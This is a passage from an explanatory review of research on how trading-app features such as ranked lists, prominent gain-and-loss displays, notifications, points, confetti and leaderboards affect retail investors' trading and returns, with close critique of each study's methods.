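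The main analysis used companies within $50 million of the cut-off. Those counted as listed were worth between $300 million and $350 million and were among the 20 biggest overnight movers above the line. There is no top 20 below the line to compare them with, so Barber and colleagues matched each one to the company worth $250 million to $300 million whose overnight move was closest in size. They discarded matches in which one move was more than twice the other. The matching was good but not perfect, with an average move of 9.0% for the listed companies and 7.8% for the others, and the size of the moves did not jump at $300 million. They then repeated the analysis with wider bands, which bring in more companies but make the two groups less alike. The estimates of b₁, with standard errors in brackets, were:

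| Band on each side | Straight lines (N = 1) | Curves (N = 2) | Curves (N = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 96 (39) | 116 (54) | 247 (79) |
| $75 million | 91 (37) | 110 (61) | 97 (80) |
| $100 million | 78 (33) | 131 (54) | 175 (73) |
| $125 million | 49 (27) | 102 (42) | 148 (59) |

The standard error measures chance variation, and an estimate about twice its standard error would seldom arise by chance. Nine of the twelve estimates are at least that large, and all twelve are positive, so the list probably brought in buyers. The number of buyers is much less certain, since the estimates range from 49 to 247. Even the lower estimates are large for small companies, as the median stock on Robinhood had only 160 holders, but stocks that have just moved 9% overnight are not typical.

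Barber and colleagues also ran a placebo test at $250 million, using companies worth between $200 million and $300 million, none of which could appear on the list. The jumps there were 58, −11 and −111 for the three versions of the equation, and none is distinguishable from zero. But the standard error on the 58 is 43, so the test is too noisy to rule out a false jump of 96, the same size as the main result.

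Nobody outside Robinhood had a record of the list, because the algorithm was proprietary and the ranking changed throughout the day. So Barber and colleagues inferred which stocks were on it from their overnight price moves, and for the same reason they didn't compare the 20th stock with the 21st. Mistakes about which stocks were listed probably make the estimate too low. If only half of the stocks they counted as listed were actually on the screen, a jump of 96 holders would mean that appearing there added 192.

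A more awkward problem is that $300 million is a conventional dividing line between "micro-cap" and "small-cap" companies, so other stock-screening tools may start to include a company at the same point. Repeating the comparison with retail trades at other brokers would show whether buying jumps there too. Even with that doubt, the $300 million comparison is much better evidence about the list than the mixture of gainers and losers. (It concerns purchases only. The stocks that Robinhood customers rushed into tended to do badly afterwards.)

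### Tenth place and eleventh

Newspaper rankings had the same kind of cut-off long before trading apps existed. From 1994, the *Wall Street Journal* published a quarterly list of the ten mutual funds with the highest returns over the previous 12 months in each of several categories. Kaniel and Parham found that in the following quarter, funds in tenth place took in 31% more new money relative to their size than funds in eleventh, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. These figures imply that a $100 million fund would attract about $9.3 million in tenth place and about $7.1 million in eleventh.

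Which fund finished tenth was largely a matter of chance. A fund ranked tenth at the start of the last day had more than a one in four chance of dropping out of the top ten that day. Inflows showed no comparable jump at other ranks. The table contained no new information, since anyone could have worked out the ranking from published returns before the newspaper came out.

The *Journal* printed similar tables in its back pages in the months between these quarterly reviews. Kaniel and Parham found no jump in inflows at the tenth-place cutoff after those tables appeared, and concluded that a mention increases inflows only when it is prominent.

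Jonathan Reuter, an economist at Boston College, reviewed an early draft at a conference. In *Discussion of "WSJ Category Kings"*, Reuter (2014) largely accepted that chance decided which funds fell just above or below the cutoff, but noted that the eleventh-placed fund was hard to identify. The *Journal* ranked one company's sample of funds while Kaniel and Parham used another, so the eleventh fund in their data wasn't always the one that had just missed the page. The newspaper also printed daily "score cards" of the top 15 funds in a category, so some eleventh-placed funds were published too. Both problems blur the difference between the groups and would make the 31% too low.

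Reuter's examples also weaken the conclusion about prominence. The October 2004 quarterly table ranked funds by 12-month return, but the monthly tables printed just before and after it ranked them by return since January. If that was the usual practice, the back-page tables differed from the quarterly ones in ranking rule as well as position.

Funds that made the list, especially those in sixth to tenth place, went on to buy more and larger advertisements, so the 31% combines the effect of being on the page with the effect of the funds' own publicity about it. The combined figure is useful to a fund company deciding how much a top-ten place is worth, but the effect of the list alone on readers may be much smaller. The incentive to make the list was strong enough that funds near the cut-off took extra risks to get onto it.

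### Five recommended funds

Zhu, He and Hu (2023), in *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, also compared neighbours in a ranking, using mutual funds sold on a large e-commerce platform. When a customer opened a fund's page, the platform displayed the five other funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year. Everyone saw the same five, because regulators in China and the United States restrict personalised investment recommendations to licensed advisers. They compared the funds ranked third to fifth with those ranked sixth to eighth, using purchases by 12,441 customers in 2015 and 2016.

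In one study, recommended funds received 5.6% more purchases. Two placebo tests, which compared fourth place with fifth and sixth place with seventh, found no significant difference. This supports the claim that the recommendation cut-off matters, not just a higher rank.

The 5.6% is doubtful because of how Zhu and colleagues seem to have calculated it. They analysed the logarithm of the number of purchases of each fund on each day. Five types of fund, six ranks and 731 days give 21,930 possible combinations, and their analysis includes 21,834 of them. But only 4,618 investments in their data began with a purchase of one of these funds, so on most days nobody in the sample can have started an investment in a given fund. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every count, but the resulting coefficient no longer translates into a percentage. A fund whose average rises from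 0.20 to 0.28 purchases a day has gained 40%, but the average logarithm of one plus the count rises by only about 0.055. If Zhu and colleagues added one, the recommendations may have had a far larger proportional effect than they report.

The same problem affects the conclusion that recommendations influence poorer and less educated investors most. The coefficient was 0.040 for investors with low socioeconomic status and 0.016 for those with high status. But the low-status group had 9,657 people and the high-status group only 929, and a small group makes few purchases, which keeps its coefficient low however its members react. Because the low-status group was about ten times as large but its coefficient was only two and a half times as large, the recommendations may have generated about four times as many extra purchases per person in the high-status group.

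Customers who bought recommended funds earned 0.9 basis points (0.009 percentage points) less than those who bought the funds just below, or about 9 cents on $1,000. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the people who bought recommended funds may have differed from those who didn't.

Any comparison between neighbours can overstate a list's effect if the unlisted neighbour loses the customers that the listed one gains. Suppose the fifth and sixth funds would each have had 100 purchases without any recommendations, and the list moves three buyers from the sixth to the fifth. The listed fund now has 103 purchases and the other has 97, a gap of about 6%, but the listed fund gained only 3% and total purchases did not change. The *Wall Street Journal* and Top Movers comparisons can overstate effects in the same way. These designs show that lists influence which product people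 buy, but they provide little evidence on whether people buy more in total.

### Chinese funds that joined the apps

Chinese regulators began letting technology companies sell mutual funds in 2012. The largest platforms, Tiantian and Ant Financial, sorted funds by default by their raw return over the past 12 months. In *FinTech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution*, Hong, Lu and Pan (2023) compared how a fund changed after joining these platforms with funds that had not yet joined. They could do this because funds joined at different dates, mostly within the first two years.

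They measured performance chasing, meaning how much more new money goes to funds with high past returns. They divided funds into ten groups by their return over the past 12 months. Before joining a platform, share funds in the top group attracted 6.6 percentage points more new money per quarter than other funds, relative to their size. After joining, the gap widened by 14.2 points to about 21. For a fund with $100 million, that would mean attracting almost $21 million more than other funds each quarter, up from $6.6 million more.

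Joining a platform, however, gives a fund more than a place in a ranking. Tiantian and Ant Financial waived 90% of the upfront sales charge. Buying took a few taps in an app people already used to call taxis and order food. The funds also reached millions of potential customers, many of whom may never have owned a fund. New and inexperienced investors often favour recent winners, so the larger customer base could explain stronger performance chasing even if the app listed funds in random order.

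Hong and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the ranking from the other effects of joining a platform. They found a similar effect among funds whose sales charges fell a lot and those whose charges fell only a little, which counts against lower costs as the main cause. They also considered screen size. A phone shows about 8 to 12 funds before the customer has to scroll, and joining raised inflows by an average of 23 points for funds ranked in the top 12, but by only 5.7 points for those ranked 19th to 30th. The difference could come from what is on the screen, or from new customers who want only the very best past performers and are willing to scroll to find them.

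The default sort order provides better evidence. The app listed share funds by 12-month return unless customers chose another order. Inflows to the top ten funds on that list rose by 30 points after the funds joined the app, compared with only about 20 points for the top ten by 9-month or 15-month return. An investor who wants a winner has no obvious reason to prefer 12 months to 9 or 15, so the difference probably comes from the app's listing order. Hong and colleagues then compared the 12-month ranking with 26 alternatives, one at a time. It predicted inflows better than all but the 6-month return, which customers could also choose in the app. The apps didn't show a fund's rank among its own company's funds, and the study found no increase in the effect of that rank.

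The 14.2-point total is less certain than this evidence about sort order. As a placebo test, Hong and colleagues randomly shuffled which funds had joined a platform 1,000 times. An effect as large as the real one appeared in about one shuffle in 20 for share funds and one in 500 for mixed funds, which can also hold bonds. The total is uncertain partly because around 80% of funds were on each of the top platforms by 2014, leaving few others for comparison in later years. Money may also have moved from funds off the platforms to funds on them, and that money would be counted twice in the gap. The ranking probably steered a good deal of money, but how much of the 14.2 points it accounts for is unknown.

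### The same facts in a more prominent place

*The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior* (Frydman and Wang, 2017) examines how a broker displayed customers' own investments, rather than which products an app or newspaper chose to show. One branch of a Chinese broker changed its online portfolio page on 1 October 2004. The page already showed the current price of each stock a customer held. The redesign added what the customer had paid and how much they had gained or lost, with gains in red and losses in blue. Before the redesign, customers could find these figures in three clicks.

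If people are reluctant to sell at a loss, a page that prominently displays their losses should strengthen the disposition effect. Frydman and Wang tested this by comparing customers who traded online with customers of the same branch who traded by phone or in person and did not use the page. On an average day before the redesign, online customers sold 7.4% of the stocks they held at a gain and 2.5% of those they held at a loss, a disposition effect of 4.9 percentage points. After the redesign, this effect grew by 0.85 percentage points more among online customers than among the others. In the published version, Frydman and Wang (2020) give the increase as 17%.

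In the draft's quarterly figures, the gap between the groups opened mainly because the disposition effect fell among customers who traded by phone or in person, whom the web page redesign should not have affected. If something had happened to that group alone in October 2004, the comparison would be invalid. Frydman and Wang therefore obtained data from a second branch in the same city, where the online page had displayed gains and losses all along. The disposition effect fell there at the same time, so the fall was probably general, and online customers at the first branch would probably have shared it if the redesign had not offset it.

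Other checks support this reading. The difference between the two groups had been steady in the quarters before the redesign. When the analysis used a false date, October 2007, the disposition effect rose by about the same amount in both groups. China had no tax on capital gains, so customers had no tax reason to sell losers.

It is harder to establish that the redesign changed only attention. The broker told online customers about the new page when they first logged in, and some may have taken its prominent gains and losses as a hint about what to act on. One new figure was labelled "break-even price", which suggests that selling above it is the right thing to do. And although the information was already available to everyone, a customer who had forgotten what a stock cost and had never made the three clicks learned something new from the page.

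Frydman and Wang's best evidence that attention played a role is that the disposition effect rose more among customers who already tended to sell whichever stocks stood out in their portfolios. Some people, for example, are especially likely to sell the stocks whose names come first or last in the alphabet, which can't reflect any view about the companies.

### A button that sells the bet

Brown and Yang (2016), in *Salience and the Disposition Effect*, studied a similar change at Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other and can sell a bet during the match. In February 2011 Betfair introduced Cash-Out, a yellow bar that showed customers how much they would gain or lose by selling at that moment and included a button to sell. Before then, customers had to remember the price they had paid and calculate the gain or loss themselves.

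The data cover 2,143 English Premier League football matches between 2008 and 2014, second by second. They include no customer accounts, so Brown and Yang used a bet's average price before kick-off as an estimate of what people had paid. Over the whole period, somebody sold in 16.9% of the seconds when a bet was worth more than that price and in 9.9% of the seconds when it was worth less. The difference widened by 4.2 percentage points after Cash-Out was introduced.

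The button made gains and losses more visible and selling much easier. Sales of losing bets also became more frequent after 2011. If convenience alone raised all selling by half, sales of losing bets would rise from, say, 8% of seconds to 12%, and sales of winning bets from 13% to 19.5%. The gap would widen from 5 percentage points to 7.5 even though nobody's preference for selling winners had changed.

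Data on people who had bet against a team partly answer this objection. Before Cash-Out, they were 0.7 points more likely to close a losing bet than a winning one. That gap disappeared after the button was introduced, whereas it would have grown if the button had simply multiplied all activity. This suggests that the button tilted people towards taking profits, although the ease of pressing it may have mattered as much as the figures beside it.

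Every Betfair customer got Cash-Out at about the same time, so there is no untreated group. Brown and Yang compared the 2008–09 season with 2009–10, both before Cash-Out existed, and found no change in the disposition effect. That rules out a steady drift in those two years, but not a change between 2011 and 2014 in who was betting or on what devices. The evidence for an effect of display is therefore weaker here than at the Chinese broker, where customers without the new page provided a comparison.

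### What the advisers could see

A screen can also influence investors' decisions through their advisers. Andries, Bonelli and Sraer (2024), in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, studied Portzamparc, a French broker whose advisers spoke to its wealthy clients by phone. Until January 2018, the advisers could see the purchase price of each stock a client held and whether the client was in profit. The firm then removed this information from the advisers' screens. The clients' own screens did not change, and clients still made the final decision on every trade.

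Andries and colleagues compared 3,756 clients who spoke to their adviser about two to four times a month with 748 who did so less than once a month. The firm had sorted clients into these groups when they joined, based on how much contact they wanted. The study measured the disposition effect by dividing the share of winning stocks that clients sold by the share of losing stocks they sold, so a ratio of 1 means no disposition effect. Before 2018 the ratio was about 1.5 in both groups. Afterwards it fell to about 1.1 in the frequent-contact group and stayed near 1.5 in the other.

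The advisers had apparently been reinforcing their clients' habit of selling winners, perhaps because they shared it or because selling at a profit is easier to discuss with a client. Of the display studies, this one is closest to consulting a chatbot, because the clients whose decisions changed never saw the altered screen. If a broker's AI assistant has access to a customer's gains and losses, those figures might shape its suggestions even when the customer hasn't asked about them.

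The result is hard to attribute to general market conditions. Of the 45 advisers, 41 served clients of both kinds, and the difference remained when Andries and colleagues compared clients of the same adviser in the same month. It also remained when they matched the groups on portfolio size, number of stocks and how often clients sold.

But the new screen also made the firm's ratings of stocks' momentum, meaning how strongly their prices had been rising, more prominent. Most of the change came from clients selling fewer winners, which would also happen if high ratings discouraged advisers from recommending a sale. Andries and colleagues report that the ratings did not affect clients' selling, and advisers had already received them before 2018. The firm also redesigned the screen specifically to reduce the disposition effect, and if managers talked to advisers about the problem as well, the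 estimate includes the effect of those conversations.

After the change, the monthly returns of clients in frequent contact also rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to other clients' returns. This reflected a shift towards stocks that had been rising and away from stocks that were cheap relative to book value. The relative increase was no longer statistically significant once Andries and colleagues adjusted for these and other common sources of risk.

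Unlike the Chinese broker, Portzamparc took information away from its advisers, so the study measures the effect of not knowing a client's gains and losses. It can't show whether merely making the figures less prominent would have changed the advisers' behavior.

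## Do points, prizes and celebrations make people trade more?

Points increased trading in both of the large experiments that tested them. Celebrations had a smaller effect, and leaderboards either made no clear difference or reduced trading. Most of the evidence on rewards comes from online experiments like these, in which researchers build a simulated trading app, give a feature to randomly chosen participants and count their trades. Rewards in real apps are harder to study. Outsiders can partly reconstruct the rules behind notifications and ranked lists, so economists can compare stocks just above a cut-off with those just below. Rewards rarely allow this, because a broker that shows confetti after a first trade shows it to everyone who makes one, and a points scheme usually opens to all customers on the same day. It is much less certain whether real customers would respond as strongly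 as the participants did.

### Points worth less than a cent

In *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's markets regulator, had 2,430 people each invest $10,000 of play money in six invented stocks, whose prices copied those of real technology companies. Participants could trade for free in each of seven simulated weeks. They earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more if their portfolio did well. A randomly chosen group of 811 also received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Every 1,200 points were worth one cent, so even someone who traded every stock every week could earn only about eight cents from them.

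The people who received points averaged 25.5 trades, compared with 18.4 in the control group. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and income, the Commission estimated the difference at 7.2 trades, or 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 9.0 trades. Each person earned about 0.6 cents from the extra trades.

People will apparently trade more for a tiny reward, but in this experiment the extra trades cost them nothing. A participant with no idea which stock would rise lost nothing on average by selling one to buy another, and the two trades together earned a sixth of a cent. The two groups ended with nearly identical balances of about $12,400. The 39% increase is a good estimate of how people respond to points when trading is free and the money is not theirs, but we can learn little from it about what they would do with their savings.

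In the UK experiment, the FCA gave 9,140 people from an online panel 50 pence each of real money, shown on screen as 10,000 experimental pounds, to divide among six companies' shares and three funds. For the next five minutes they could keep trading for a fee of 2% of each trade's value, or switch to typing short codes and earn a penny for each. Prices moved unpredictably around a steady upward trend, so the best plan was to invest once, leave the portfolio alone and type.

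The FCA assigned each person to a plain app or to an app with one added feature. The points group received 1,000 points after their first investments and then had a 70% chance of another 1,000 with each purchase. More points raised their chance of winning £10. The notification group saw a new message every 15 seconds. A third group saw prices flash red and green, and a fourth saw how their returns ranked against those of earlier participants.

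| | Number of trades | Shares bought | Share of trades in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain app | 13.6 | about 140 | 36% |
| Notifications | +1.5 (11%) | +11.4 | +3.5 points |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6 (12%) | +9.8 | +2 points |
| Leaderboard | no clear change | +8.6 | no clear change |
| Flashing prices | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The prize was £10 and about 10,000 people were in the draw, so a place in it was worth 0.1 pence on average. All four groups typed fewer codes than the control group, by between 1.1 and 3.8 codes, so the people chasing points gave up at least a penny of earnings, more than ten times the value of a place in the draw. But people who didn't know how many others were competing could not have worked this out, and £10 was twenty times the original stake. Part of the 12% may therefore be an ordinary response to a prize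 that looked large.

The FCA suggests that its experiment found a smaller effect than Ontario's 39% because its participants paid fees. That is plausible, but Ontario also gave points with certainty and for sales as well as purchases, and its participants had no paid task to do instead. An experiment that randomly varied the fee would show how much it matters.

None of the four features left people with a riskier portfolio at the end, when about 30% of the control group's holdings were in the riskiest investments. But notifications and points did raise the share of trades in those investments, apparently because people both bought and sold more of them. Notifications may have had this effect because the FCA sent them only about medium- and high-risk shares and worded some as questions, such as "Is it time to buy or sell?" Points did not direct people to riskier shares in this way, and their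 effect on risky trades was smaller.

Among people under 35, every feature except the flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. Notifications and points increased trading more among women than among men, and people with low financial literacy responded more than others to the leaderboard and the flashing prices. The FCA adjusted only its main comparisons for the number of tests it ran, so these subgroup results and the result on risky trades are more likely to be due to chance.

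Participants' returns did not differ clearly between the groups, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Each extra trade lowered a person's return by about 0.1 percentage points, while returns typically varied by 28.6 points between people. Detecting the effect of one or two extra trades on returns would have required roughly half a million people in each group.

### Who chooses the confetti?

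Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, in *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, tested confetti and achievement badges in a randomised online experiment. In the version the FCA describes, people traded a virtual asset in five-minute rounds while its price changed every five seconds. Confetti and badges together raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. Unlike the regulators' experiments, this one also examined how much of the difference between gamified and plain platforms comes from the kinds of people who prefer each.

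To see how an experiment can separate the two, suppose that researchers find out which app each person would choose and then assign the apps at random. People who like confetti make 30 trades on an app that has it and 27 on a plain one. People who prefer a plain app make 20 trades on it. If everyone used the app of their choice, the gap between the two apps would be 30 − 20 = 10 trades. The design accounts for 30 − 27 = 3 of these, and selection accounts for the other 27 − 20 = 7. In general,

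E(Y¹ | G) − E(Y⁰ | P) = [E(Y¹ | G) − E(Y⁰ | G)] + [E(Y⁰ | G) − E(Y⁰ | P)],

where Y¹ is a person's trading with the features and Y⁰ without them, and G and P stand for people who prefer gamified and plain platforms. The first bracket is the effect of the design on the people who would choose it, and the second is selection.

Data from real brokers give only the left side of this equation. They don't show E(Y⁰ | G), how much people who prefer the app with confetti would trade on a plain one, because those people have chosen the other app. An experiment that only assigned apps at random would measure the average effect of the features, but it wouldn't show which participants would have chosen them. Making the split requires both observing which app people choose and assigning apps at random.

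Chapkovski and colleagues attribute 70% of the difference in trading to who chose each platform and 30% to the design. Participants with lower financial literacy tended to prefer the gamified platforms. People who preferred gamified platforms traded more erratically, while those who preferred plain ones were more likely to trade against recent price movements.

The FCA, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that confetti and badges raised trading by 12.5% among people who said they preferred gamified platforms. The features seem to work best on the people most likely to choose them, so the 5.17% average probably understates their effect on a gamified broker's own customers. Design accounts for 30% of the gap in trading between the platforms, so the whole gap was about 17% if design's share is the 5.17% increase, or about 42% if it is the 12.5% increase.

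Choosing between two screens in an experiment is much simpler than choosing a broker. Real brokers differ in fees, products and advertising, which attract different people, so selection could account for even more than 70% of the differences between them.

None of these figures measures the effect of confetti alone. In a French laboratory experiment that the FCA summarises, confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on how much risk people took. Badges for risky portfolios led people to put more money into the risky asset, and badges for safe portfolios led them to put more into the safe one. Confetti drew much of the criticism of Robinhood, but there is very little evidence that it changes trading by itself.

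### Leaderboards and other people's trades

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, a 2024 follow-up with 3,509 people and a similar simulation, tested a leaderboard that showed one group how their weekly returns ranked against those of other traders. They made about 2.5 fewer trades than the control group, a fall of 14%, although the Commission had expected competition to make them trade more.

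People near the top and bottom of the ranking traded less, and those in the middle traded more. Perhaps people near the top had a lead to protect and those near the bottom gave up. But the Commission did not assign ranks at random, and a person's rank depended partly on their earlier trades, so the pattern is only weak evidence that rank affected trading. Both the Canadian and the British leaderboards ranked people by returns, and one that ranked them by number of trades might well have the opposite effect.

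Other features in the Ontario experiments changed which stocks people traded without increasing the number of trades. In the 2022 experiment, a list of the three most-traded stocks raised those stocks' share of the value traded from 44% to 50%, which fits the field evidence that ranked lists steer purchases. In the follow-up, a feed of invented posts by other traders increased the share of trading in the stocks it promoted by 12%, relative to the control group. Showing people the trades of a successful investor, which they could copy by hand, increased it by 18%. That investor made 22 trades, more than the control group's average of 18, but the people who could copy them did not trade more than the control group. They apparently replaced some of their own ideas with someone else's. (A table showing how many people had bought and sold each stock had no clear effect on either measure.)

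Ontario has since tried using the same devices to help investors diversify. According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the Commission's website for investors, more than 4,000 Canadians took part in an experiment that rewarded them for spreading play money across eight stocks. Badges, a leaderboard, a score and personal goals each increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. As with the French badges, the effect depended on which behaviour the designers rewarded.

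### Seventeen brokers' app updates

The main attempt to measure how game-like features affect real trading is Eduard Yelagin's 2024 paper *Gamification of Stock Trading: Losers and Winners*. According to LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game*, it covers 1,419 updates to the apps of 17 large US brokers between 2018 and 2021, and retail trades in 1,404 stocks. Yelagin used the developers' notes to separate updates that might have added game-like features from those that fixed bugs, and identified retail trades by their prices in public records, much as Moss did in studying notifications.

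The comparison with bug fixes makes sense because any update may bring people back to an app they had neglected. If trading rises more after a game-like update than after a bug fix, the difference may be due to the new features. According to *Gamification of Stock Trading* (Kovbasyuk, 2024), a set of slides discussing the paper, the game-like updates did not bring in more retail traders, but they led retail traders to trade more intensively and lowered their returns.

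Yelagin's criteria for game-like updates were too broad. Yelagin counted an update as "potentially gamified" if its description mentioned design, colours, fonts, notifications, referrals, rewards or leaderboards. A description saying that tax documents now use a larger font would count, and so would one announcing that the broker had abolished its leaderboard. Kovbasyuk suggested having a language model classify the descriptions instead.

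Random mistakes of this kind would make the estimate smaller than the true effect, but these probably aren't random. A note that mentions a new design often describes a major release, which may also bring new products and coincide with an advertising campaign, so the comparison would be partly between big updates and small ones. And because notifications count as game-like features, even a correct estimate would not show whether points or prizes have any effect.

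The timing of the updates is another problem. The 1,419 updates amount to nearly seven a week, so at almost any moment some broker had just released one. The public records don't identify the customer's broker, so a rise in trading after one broker's update may come from another's customers. Brokers may also release bug fixes just after their apps fail on hectic days, when trading is about to fall back to normal. Compared with that fall, an update that had no effect would seem to have increased trading. The study is therefore weak evidence about rewards in particular, though it does concern real money.

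### When Robinhood dropped the confetti

In spring 2021, Robinhood removed the confetti it had shown on customers' screens since 2016 at milestones such as a first trade or a successful referral, according to Finextra, a financial technology news site. Removing a feature can be as informative as adding one, and Yelagin's data cover that period, but no published study appears to have isolated the effect of the change.

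The effect of removing Robinhood's confetti is hard to measure. Robinhood replaced the confetti with new celebratory animations, so a before-and-after comparison would measure the difference between two kinds of celebration. It made the change for all its customers, so researchers could compare them only with other brokers' customers, and Robinhood's year had differed from theirs in ways that could have changed who used the app and how much they traded. Robinhood had restricted trading in GameStop shares during the Reddit-driven frenzy, faced about 46 proposed class actions, paid a $65 million federal fine in December 2020, and was preparing to go public. Researchers also couldn't have tracked how many customers held each stock, because Robinhood had stopped publishing that number in August 2020.

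Robinhood could still use its own records to compare confetti with the animation that replaced it. Customers who made their first trade in the week before the switch saw confetti, and those who made it in the week after saw the new animation. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the first group traded more over the next three months, confetti would be the likely reason. The effect would probably be small, because confetti marked milestones rather than every trade, but Robinhood has enough customers to detect a small effect.

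### From play money to real accounts

People trade far less often in real life than in the experiments. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025), in *Playing the market*, studied 176,159 active investors on several of the UK's largest trading apps, using records from seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. The median investor made 0.4 trades a month. Participants in the control group of the UK experiment averaged 13.6 trades in five minutes, which would take that investor nearly three years. People who sign up for a trading experiment seem to trade because that is what they came to do. We can't tell from a 12% increase in such frequent trading whether a feature would persuade someone who hasn't traded for months to open the app.

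Notifications allow a rough check on the UK experiment, because researchers have also measured their effect at a real broker. In the experiment, each person in the notification group received about 20 messages and made 1.5 more trades than the control group, or 75 extra trades per 1,000 notifications. Arnold and colleagues found about 14 extra trades per 1,000 notifications at a contracts-for-difference broker. So the experiment correctly showed that notifications increase trading, but it overstated the effect of each message about fivefold, presumably because participants were already looking at the screen.

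Ontario's 2022 participants also differed from real investors in showing no disposition effect, because they held on to rising stocks at a high rate. The Commission suggests that they were less averse to risk than people trading their own money. If play money removes one of the best-documented habits of retail investors, it may also distort their response to points.

These differences make the experiments' percentages unreliable for real accounts, though not all of them exaggerate the effects. A five-minute session can't show whether a reward becomes a habit or loses its appeal. It also can't show whether a prize draw attracts new customers or leads existing ones to deposit more. The FCA tested its features one at a time, but a real app may combine many.

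In the data from real accounts, the median user of an app with five or more digital engagement practices made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with one or none. If five features each raised trading by 12% and their effects multiplied, trading would increase by about 76%, far short of sevenfold. The features may well have larger effects together, or over months, than the experiments suggest. But the feature-heavy apps also had younger customers with much smaller portfolios, and only they offered cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference. On those apps, 16% of customers averaged ten or more trades a month, or 7.4% when people who traded contracts for difference are excluded. Gathergood and colleagues do not treat the sevenfold gap as an effect of the features.

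They asked the firms for any tests of the features' effects, and none had run one by the end of 2022. Their data suggest another approach, since about one investor in ten was active on more than one app. Comparing how the same person trades on a plain app and on a feature-heavy one would remove lasting differences between people, such as age or a taste for risk. But people may use the two apps for different purposes. Someone who keeps retirement savings on the plain app and £200 to play with on the other would trade more on the second even without points, prizes or confetti.

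## Did the investors end up worse off?

Most studies that isolate the effect of a trading app's feature on investors' behaviour don't measure their returns, and most that track returns can't show which losses the feature caused. The clearest causal evidence of avoidable losses comes from a legal limit on leverage, not from a change to an app.

### The stocks everyone rushed into

Barber and colleagues studied what happened to a stock after many Robinhood customers bought it at once. Each day, among stocks that had gained holders and started with at least 100, they selected the 0.5% with the largest percentage rise in holders. This gave 4,884 episodes between May 2018 and August 2020. In the average episode, the stock gained 1,100 holders and rose 14% that day. Over the next 20 trading days, it returned 4.7% less than the market.

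The losses were larger when the buying was more intense. When the number of holders rose by at least 10% in a day, the stock then lagged the market by 1.8%. When the number rose by at least 750%, which happened only 45 times, the stock lagged by 19.6%.

Some customers had bought before the price jumped, so Barber and colleagues also compared the average price customers paid with the average price they received, from 10 days before each episode to 20 days after it. They valued unsold shares at the final day's price. As a group, customers did about 5.5% worse than if they had invested the same money in an S&P 500 index fund at the same times.

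Stocks that have just jumped often fall back anyway, but when Barber and colleagues adjusted for this tendency, the five-day loss shrank only from 2.9% to 2.6%. Losses also followed episodes in which the price had dropped overnight before customers rushed in. They found no detectable loss for companies worth more than $1 billion, whose share prices small investors can hardly move. These results suggest that the buying itself pushed prices too high.

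These results don't show how much of the buying the app caused. The 4.7% figure comes from an event study of buying rushes, regardless of their cause. Using the same method, 73% of the episodes also appear in trades by retail investors in general, partly because those trades include Robinhood's own. The comparison at the $300 million cut-off comes closer to isolating the effect of the Top Movers list, but it measures purchases, not later returns.

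Comparing the later returns of companies just above and just below $300 million would help estimate what the list cost customers, but it would not be enough. The cost to a customer is the difference between the return on the listed stock and the return on whatever they would have bought instead. Someone who would otherwise have picked a different fashionable stock may have lost nothing by following the list.

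### Why the group did not clearly lose

Robinhood's customers as a whole did not reliably underperform. Barber and colleagues built a portfolio that copied customers' holdings, assuming that each new holder invested the same amount. After adjustment for the market and other common sources of risk, the portfolio gained 0.021% a day, with a standard error of 0.027%. Ivo Welch, an economist who used the same ownership counts, also found no underperformance against standard benchmarks, according to Barber and colleagues. Welch found that customers mainly held stocks that had long traded in large volumes.

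The estimate is too imprecise to rule out substantial losses. Over a year of 252 trading days, it amounts to a gain of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8% to a gain of 19%.

The losses from buying rushes are well within that range. The 4,884 episodes brought in about 5.4 million new holdings. If all holdings were the same size, a 4.7% loss on each new one would equal the full value of about 250,000 holdings. Customers had just under 15 million holdings on an average day, so the rushes would have cost the group about 1.7% over 26 months, or 0.8% a year. The buying rushes could therefore have hurt the people who joined them without visibly lowering the group's return.

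### Were the extra trades worse trades?

A feature that adds trades does little harm if those trades are as good as the rest and cost little to make. Moss tested their quality by measuring how well the balance of retail purchases and sales predicted a stock's return over the following week. After a notification about a price rise, the same tilt towards buying predicted a return 0.05 percentage points higher than before the notification. There was no significant change after a notification about a price fall. Moss concluded that Robinhood's notifications and displays did not meaningfully change how well informed retail trading was.

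Moss also warns that trades made just before a notification are an imperfect benchmark for individual performance. Retail trading was already rising in the hour before, so the comparison is with people reacting to the same price move, not with people who left their investments alone.

This also shouldn't be read as a finding about wealth, because such tests count stocks, not dollars. Suppose investors buy $10 of each of 99 stocks that go on to beat the market by 1%, and $5,000 of one stock that lags it by 10%. They picked well 99 times out of 100, but relative to the market they gained $9.90 on those stocks and lost $500 on the other. Moss's result is therefore compatible with the losses that Barber and colleagues found after buying rushes.

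Yelagin's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays in Gamification, Innovation, and Cybersecurity* (2025), reports that retail traders' returns fell and became more volatile after brokers added 142 game-like features to their apps. LeCompte's summary puts the cumulative return 28% lower than after bug fixes, but doesn't give the returns being compared. The difference would be small if the return was 0.72% instead of 1%, but enormous if it was 28 percentage points lower.

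The finding on volatility is weaker than it sounds because, according to Kovbasyuk, Yelagin squared returns without first subtracting their average. A trader who lost exactly 2% every day would score as highly volatile on that measure, although the returns never varied. Yelagin also found that other people gained, because market makers bear less risk when they fill orders from people who know little about where the price is heading. Part of what retail traders lost may therefore have reached other investors as cheaper trading.

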